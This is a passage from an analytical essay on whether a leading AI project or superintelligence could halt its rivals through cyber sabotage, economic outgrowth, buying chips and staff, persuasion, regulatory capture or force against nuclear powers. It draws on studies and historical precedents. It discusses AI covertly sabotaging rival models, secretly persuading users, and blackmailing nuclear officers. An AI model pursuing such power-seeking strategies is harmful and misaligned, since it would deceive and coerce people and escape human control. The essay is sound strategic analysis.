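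## Could it stop rivals by sabotage, money or persuasion?

A leader might be able to stop its rivals without a treaty or a war. It could secretly damage their projects, buy up what they need, or persuade governments to ban them.

### What sabotage would have to achieve

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory. An AI could therefore attempt sabotage early, before anyone had built factories or robots for it.

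An open attack would wipe a rival's models and shut down its machines. The rival would notice at once but might not lose much. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they would lose the work since the last surviving copy and the time needed to secure their systems again. A hidden attack would introduce small faults that made the rival's models worse without anyone knowing why. False but plausible research results could also mislead its staff. Hidden sabotage could last longer, because training runs often disappoint even without sabotage, but it would stop working once someone found the cause.

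Sabotage mostly delays rivals. If a leader three months ahead delayed every rival by 18 months, its lead would grow to 21 months. If capability doubled every three months, the leader would go from being twice as capable as its nearest rival to 128 times as capable. The longer lead might give some other method time to work.

The length of the leader's lead depends on the rival that the attacks delay least. If the leader has six rivals and each attack independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A project the leader doesn't know about would escape entirely, and so would people running published models on offline computers. To stop rivals rather than just delay them, the leader would have to keep attacking people who now expected it.

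### AI and cyberattacks in late 2026

AI has made ordinary cyberattacks faster and cheaper. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that security teams designed to test their own defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

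These attackers mostly succeed against organisations that neglect basic security. A leader in AI would have a much better model, perhaps an unreleased one, but its targets would also be harder to breach. A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more relevant evidence. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the institute's hardest hacking range, a practice network for attackers. The institute hadn't planted a flaw in it, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and fix flaws within hours.

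AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed login details. These break-ins are worrying for people who want to keep AI under control, but they don't show whether an AI could disable a well-defended rival.

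### What defenders gain from the same tools

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can fix it first. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also describes using AI to detect and investigate intrusions and to respond to them automatically. Owners are already fixing flaws in large numbers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

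Even so, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker can let an AI try many things and ignore the failures, but a bank that lets an AI change its payment system risks breaking it. In September 2026, officials had seen record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November they had seen attacks rise too, which fits Chismon's prediction.

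AI companies may be better placed than banks to defend themselves, since they have skilled staff and a strong model of their own. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still do something that AI can't, such as niche skills, attacks that involve physical equipment, and insiders. It also expects AI hacking tools to spread. Since Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, OpenAI and a Chinese security company have developed their own tools.

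A leader a few months ahead might therefore have only those few months for its AI to find and exploit flaws that its rivals' AIs would miss. Each attack would also show the victims what to fix.

Security measures that stop a misaligned AI from breaking into other companies' computers would also stop an aligned AI from disabling a dangerous rival.

### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent for this kind of sabotage is Stuxnet, a program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, although neither has officially said so. Stuxnet made centrifuges run at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong, so Iranian engineers didn't know why their machines kept failing.

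The attack took years to prepare. The *New York Times* reporter David Sanger wrote in 2012 that the work began in 2006 and included tests on centrifuges like Iran's. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, and journalists later reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get the program inside. Intelligence agencies needed programming skill, detailed knowledge of the equipment and someone with access to the plant.

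In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Sanger reported that American officials thought the nuclear programme had been delayed by 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for a serious delay was weak, and that Iran may have benefited from discovering how vulnerable its plant was.

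Iran's nuclear programme continued throughout the sabotage. Its stock of low-enriched uranium roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, and in February 2010 it began enriching some of that uranium to a higher level. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet that June. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It then agreed to cut the number to about 6,000 in return for relief from sanctions, so the deal removed many more centrifuges than the sabotage had.

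Stuxnet is evidence that sabotage alone wouldn't stop a rival programme, but the same two-year delay could be very valuable in AI. Two years is short for a nuclear programme that has lasted decades, but it's several times as long as the top AI companies' current leads over their rivals. An AI might also prepare its attacks faster than the intelligence agencies did, and carry out many at once.

On the other hand, damage to an AI project can be easier to undo. A developer can restore a damaged model from a saved copy or move its work to another data centre, whereas a broken centrifuge has to be replaced. Lasting damage would require destroying equipment, which is harder to hide.

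A company that sabotaged its domestic competitors would also be committing a crime, and its own government could seize its computers. A state that sabotaged foreign projects wouldn't have that problem, but its victims could sabotage its projects in return.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader could avoid attacking anyone and try to become so rich that its rivals couldn't keep up. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when they all grow at the same rate their relative sizes don't change. Forethought's case for this route, as described earlier, is that AI and robots could make larger economies grow faster. It represents this growth with the equation

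*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after time *t*, and *k* is the same for every country. This is the earlier model of AI capability with *p* = 2, applied to whole economies.

For example, suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the other countries trade freely with each other, so they grow like a single economy. The two sides don't trade with or copy each other, and the leader's output takes a year to double for the first time.

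| Time since the start | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 60% |
| 7 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 67% |
| 18 months | 75% |
| 22 months | 88% |
| Just under 24 months | 99% |

Most of the change comes at the end. To reach 99%, the leader's economy must grow to about 200 times its original size, which happens just before the formula reaches infinity. Real growth would slow at some point, and if it slowed too early, the leader would never reach 99%.

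The main objection to this route is that it takes too long. The average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, and in that time the leader's share would rise by only three percentage points. By then, its rivals would have AI as good as the leader's was at the start. For growth alone to work in seven months, output would have to double in weeks from the beginning. Forethought thinks doublings that fast are plausible near the limits of technology, but technology may be far from those limits when the race begins.

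The assumption that the two sides don't trade is also unrealistic, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could afford this. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have the largest share and could outgrow the rest. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

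This reply depends on everyone losing about equally. A leader cut off from Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories might lose a much larger share of its AI industry than of its whole economy, which would be a serious problem if its growth came from AI.

Forethought's main reason for doubt is that the leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks this would become much easier once AIs did the research. No human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and the AIs could be trained not to leak. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But other countries could still learn from the products, and Forethought considers it unrealistic to stop them from getting hold of a new chip or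 robot and taking it apart.

A democracy might not want to do any of this, because shutting out friendly countries would make its own citizens poorer, at least for a while. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power would be more willing. A bloc of allies would start from a stronger position than one country, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

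If a country did get far ahead, it could use resources in space to make its advantage last. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Without new resources, a leader would eventually run out of technologies to discover, and the others would catch up. A leader that had claimed most of the solar system's energy by then would stay richer even after its technology was no longer better. But other countries might anticipate this, and it's unclear why a country with 60% of world output would get more than 60% of the new resources.

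### Buying up chips and people

A company could hurt its competitors without owning half the world economy. It might only need to buy the chips they would have used. In Forethought's account, a company whose AI was clearly better would attract more investment, and if its algorithms got more value out of each chip, it could outbid everyone else. It could then protect its monopoly by lobbying for favourable rules, fighting competition lawsuits and making the government dependent on its services.

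Buying all the chips sold in a year would be enormously expensive but not unthinkable. At 2025 H100 prices, the computing power sold that year would have cost about $400 billion. Newer chips provide the same computing power for less, but a buyer who wanted all of them would drive the price up.

A buyer who tries to corner a market can lose a fortune, as the brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt did with silver. In 1979 they bought so much that the price rose from about $6 an ounce to almost $50 by January 1980. The high price led people to melt down their cutlery and sell it, and the exchange changed its rules to restrict new purchases. The price collapsed within weeks. Chip supply can't grow as quickly as the supply of scrap silver, so a buyer of chips might have longer before new supply appeared. But governments could change the rules just as fast, and would have a strong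 reason to if one company was buying up a strategic resource.

The AI would probably also struggle to buy up existing chips. Several of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute develop competing models or have invested in companies that do, so they would be unlikely to sell the chips they needed most. China's government could forbid its companies to sell.

Hiring rivals' staff looks cheaper. A few hundred people may be critical to the top companies, and paying 300 of them $100 million each would cost $30 billion. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta soon afterwards, but OpenAI kept releasing new models. Some people care more about their project than about the money, and other people can learn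 to do the work of those who leave. If AIs took over most AI research, hiring away human staff would achieve even less.

Critics doubt that a company could earn enough to do any of this during a lead of months. In a close race, its rivals would be selling the same customers AI that was nearly as good. Money could help a leader widen its lead, but it's unlikely to shut down a project backed by a rich government.

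### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion would cost far less than buying out the competition. The leader would have to convince governments to ban its rivals but exempt the leader. AI is already better than expert humans at one part of this task, changing the mind of someone who has agreed to talk.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

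| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a conversation about something else |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

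AI could also persuade people to give away money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

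Changing opinions is also a different skill from getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with the AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A leader would therefore find it easiest to build a popular movement against its rivals where many people already wanted a ban.

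### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, people were paid to talk about a chosen topic. A company that secretly wanted to influence its users would have to wait for the topic to come up, or raise it and risk being noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such secret persuasion works.

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other people used the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

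Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have caused a swing of about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have caused a swing of 21 points.

The main reason was that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to work and money, and they added economic news and suggested topics when too few conversations gave the chatbot an opening. Even then, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it do so. Those who did changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a long argument.

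People also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could push harder, but more people would probably notice the bias, and outsiders could detect it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to be more persuasive. A very small effect might also be enough for a company with hundreds of millions of users to decide a close election. But a one-point swing wouldn't create a majority for shutting down an industry unless the public was already almost evenly divided.

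### From opinion to a ban

Even a large change in opinion would have to last long enough for a law to take effect. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from first proposal to entry into force. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within ten months, so a leader would have to keep persuading people for years while its rivals used their own AIs to argue the opposite. Experiments with a single persuader can't show who would win such a contest.

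Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A frightening accident with AI could create a similar opportunity, and a leader with a draft law ready might be able to use it. But legislators might ban the leader's AI as well.

The leader could also try to influence officials instead of the public. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry or company it is supposed to control. The leader might argue for safety licences that only it could obtain. In May 2023, Altman asked the American Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models, and critics accused the large companies of trying to shut out smaller ones. A licence requirement can be both a sensible safety rule and a barrier to competitors, so the leader wouldn't necessarily have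 to lie to get one passed.

Regulatory capture can protect a company for a long time. For much of the twentieth century, American regulators allowed AT&T to run most of the country's telephone system as a monopoly, and until 1968 it could largely prevent customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its network. A leading AI company with similar protection could stop its domestic competitors without attacking or paying them. But AT&T had no power over telephone companies in other countries, and a lawsuit by the same government that had protected its monopoly led to its break-up in 1984.

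### Persuading other governments

The people in the experiments gave up a few pence or changed a number on a scale, and they usually had no adviser to argue the other side. A foreign government asked to abandon its AI programme would have much more to lose, because it would give up wealth and military power to a competitor. Its officials would suspect the competitor's motives, and it could keep the competitor's chatbots away from them and from its citizens.

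A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than today's AI, and it would need to convince only a few leaders. But the experiments don't show that it could talk people into acting against their strongest interests. The AI beat the debaters by making more claims more quickly. That advantage matters less against a ministry that has its own AI and months to check the claims.

Governments have sometimes agreed to stop production of something when there was good evidence that it was dangerous. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. DuPont, the largest producer of them, had supported international limits since 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. A leading company can therefore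 help bring about a worldwide ban that suits its business.

But the ban applied to DuPont too. Other countries could make or buy the substitutes, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. A leader in AI might persuade other governments to stop if it offered similar terms, accepting the same limits and sharing the benefits. If it insisted on continuing alone, it would be asking them to trust it with permanent superiority. They would be even less likely to agree if they had caught it sabotaging their laboratories.

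## Could it force nuclear-armed states to stop?

A leader could try to use force to stop governments it can't persuade. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Exempting nuclear powers from the halt would therefore leave at least one of the leader's main rivals free to keep building AI, and the leader would have to expect retaliation if it attacked a nuclear power.

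### How a second strike protects a country

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do the attacker unacceptable damage. The United States keeps its weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

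Nuclear weapons make a country's size and wealth matter less in a conflict, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, an American research organisation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Conflict between great powers used to resemble a wrestling match, in which size and strength mattered most, but between nuclear powers it is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

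A country told to give up advanced AI forever would probably care a great deal, but a threat to use nuclear weapons is most believable when a country's survival is at stake. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to hit nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia didn't respond with a nuclear attack. A country leading in AI might hope to destroy a rival's data centres without provoking a nuclear response, especially if few people died. But the rival could rebuild, and each further attack would again risk nuclear retaliation.

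The leader would have to defeat a rival's nuclear second strike to escape the auction. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a system extremely good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

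According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, such a weapon would have to remove the leaders' ability or will to retaliate, destroy their weapons first, or make retaliation bearable.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker could kill the people who would order retaliation, cut their communications, or gamble that they would refuse to give the order. In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said AI was most likely to threaten nuclear command through cyberattacks. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and many parts of it are already vulnerable.

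But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and governments use several networks with different software so that one flaw can't disable them all. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a model of a secret system. Even if a cyberattack succeeded, its effects would probably be temporary. Fearon points out that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before they wore off.

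Retaliation may not require a surviving leader. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same situation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but in most accounts it would have passed the authority to launch to local commanders. The case for automating retaliation like this, described in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), is that an attacker gains less from destroying the command system. The case against it is that a false alarm could start a war.

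A superintelligence might instead brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. Fearon admits he has no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If AI can do anything that physics allows, there is no defence to discuss. This is a good reason not to base defence policy on such powers, but it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would lack them.

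### Destroying the weapons first

Strategists call an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". The hardest targets are submarines and mobile launchers because, unlike silos, they move. The attacker has to find all of them and hit them at almost the same time.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each launcher.

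AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) assessed this idea along with quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. The only improvement in detection was gradual and came from using AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

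Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also expects missile submarines to remain secure for at least 20 years. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, and ocean noise, decoys and jamming make them even harder to detect. New sensors may also help the defender more than the attacker, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where such sensors could detect American submarines.

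These forecasts might be wrong if AI compressed decades of research into a few years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. According to SLDinfo's 2026 summary, navies would have technology by 2040 that people hadn't expected until the end of the century. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to use until late in the century, and some wouldn't have gone on their first patrol by 2040. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that anyone could modify existing systems well enough to protect them from weaknesses that AI discovers.

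Mobile launchers are probably easier to find. Intelligence agencies collect more satellite images than people can examine, and AI is good at searching them. The launchers' owners can respond cheaply by putting nets over roads, building decoys and driving faster. But Russia and China usually keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so these measures might come too late against a surprise attack.

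Drones could follow launchers that had left their garrisons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons, including small drones, might also destroy command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly. But small drones would be of little use against submarines at sea or hardened silos, which take an almost direct hit by a powerful weapon to destroy.

AI can also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

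The Cold War record suggests that a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can become less secure for a time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was often able to track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also cites a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States never had enough confidence to attempt such a strike, and the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter and kept more of them in protected waters.

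### Making retaliation bearable

A first strike doesn't have to be perfect if the attacker can shoot down the missiles that survive it. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, the chance that none survive is only 0.6%. But the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each surviving missile, it would stop about 96% of them, and the chance that no missile got through would rise to 81%.

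This calculation leaves out most of what makes missile defence hard, because it assumes that every missile carries one warhead and no decoys, and that the interceptors' failures are independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a better than 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would have to fire ten interceptors at each warhead, or 2,000 in total. It would need many more if the interceptors couldn't distinguish warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

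In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the obstacle to missile defence is cost, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence is unaffordable. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the enemy's costs stayed the same, defending would be cheaper than attacking. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is office work. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

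Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At two space launch companies, research and administration make up half to about 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. To get a tenfold reduction, the companies would also need much cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this is possible, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Decoys could also restore the enemy's advantage. If a convincing decoy cost $10,000 and each one used up a $100,000 interceptor, the defence would again cost ten times as much as the attack.

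Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and a desperate country might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon thinks better missile defence would encourage such methods, and that no AI could guarantee stopping them all without near-universal mind control.

How much damage is bearable is a political question. Many academics think that even a few nuclear explosions would make victory meaningless. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A misaligned AI might not care about cities, but it would still have to protect the power stations, data centres and chip factories it depended on.

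### How fast would it have to be?

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a successful first strike. That is several times as long as the current American lead over China. The preparations would also be hard to hide, because they might include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a weaker country only temporarily. The country could strengthen its second strike, but without comparable AI it would eventually fall behind. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Some improvements would give them no warning. For example, an AI that became much better at analysing existing satellite images might reveal the positions of many launchers without anyone building anything new.

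Fearon replies that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe it and risk losing American cities if it was wrong. A superintelligence making the decision itself might be less hesitant, but it couldn't test the whole plan either.

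Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that is months ahead of its rivals but less convincing for AI that is decades ahead. With a lead of decades, the rivals' defences would be obsolete and the leader might have weapons that current studies don't cover, though someone would still have to build those weapons before they could threaten anyone.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was once the only country with a weapon this important. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often look to this period for lessons about superintelligence.

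The United States first tried to prevent rival bombs through an international agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

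Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. It wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

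Some Americans preferred force. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, argued that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The idea persisted after the United States lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week if he got the order, and the Air Force suspended him.

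The American arsenal was much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests:

| End of year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

In early 1947 none of the American atomic bombs were assembled, and a trained team needed about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but it didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The Soviet army would still have been able to advance into Western Europe.

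The monopoly wasn't very useful for making threats, either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, even though it had no atomic bomb. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year until the blockade ended.

American leaders also had political and moral reasons for restraint. According to Winter-Levy, they thought the public wouldn't accept a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or become the aggressor. They also believed they had more time than they did. Shortly before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project, tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States found out a few days later, when one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific.

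### What carries over to AI?

A leader in AI might also have very few of its new weapons at first. Missiles, satellites and drones take time to make, so its stock of them might grow as slowly as the American nuclear arsenal did. Cyberweapons would be an exception, because the leader could copy the software at once and begin a digital attack at full strength.

The leader would know more about its rivals than the United States did in 1949, because satellites can find large data centres and AI can search the images. But the leader could still misjudge a rival's progress, especially if the rival kept its best models secret.

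An attack that disabled computers would kill far fewer people than bombing 70 cities. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from a nuclear first strike from millions to tens of thousands, and notes that countries have started wars that killed that many. Leaders who believed such estimates might be more willing to attack, although the estimates leave out deaths from any retaliation.

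American restraint also depended on presidents who worried about voters, allies and their own consciences. An AI acting on its own might not have those worries. Even an AI that only advised a president could influence the decision by making success look more certain than it was.

The largest difference is that a leader in AI would face rivals that already have hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads, which makes a halt harder to impose today. The Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly, so the United States didn't have to fear a nuclear response.

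### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Countries have since bombed other countries' nuclear programmes, with mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that hadn't yet started operating. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. That programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and UN inspectors dismantled its facilities. Historians disagree about how soon Osirak could have produced material for a bomb, so the attack may have delayed Iraq or made it more determined.

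Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 seems to have worked. It destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never built another. The programme depended on one site and a foreign supplier, and civil war broke out in Syria four years later.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its leading scientists. The United States then bombed three sites, including Fordow, which lies deep under a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Iran responded by restricting inspections, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still couldn't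 confirm where the uranium was.

AI projects have some of the same weak points as the Syrian reactor. They need large sites and chips from a few foreign suppliers. But a model's weights are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium, and a country could copy them to many places before an attack.

Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even the threat of conventional retaliation can deter an attack. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but it expected a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. The United States negotiated a freeze instead, but the freeze later collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

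### Would a government let its own laboratory try?

A private laboratory that wanted to stop everyone else from building AI would first have to keep its own government from stopping it. When Yudkowsky discussed melting all GPUs, a reader asked whether he expected a major government to support the team that did it. Without that support, the reader thought, the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize its AI and use it for their own purposes.

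Yudkowsky largely accepted the problem. Even if someone solved alignment, he couldn't see how a world like today's would lead to such an act, and he didn't expect the owners of the big AI companies or their governments to knowingly approve one. But he thought this problem was easier to solve than alignment. He could at least imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

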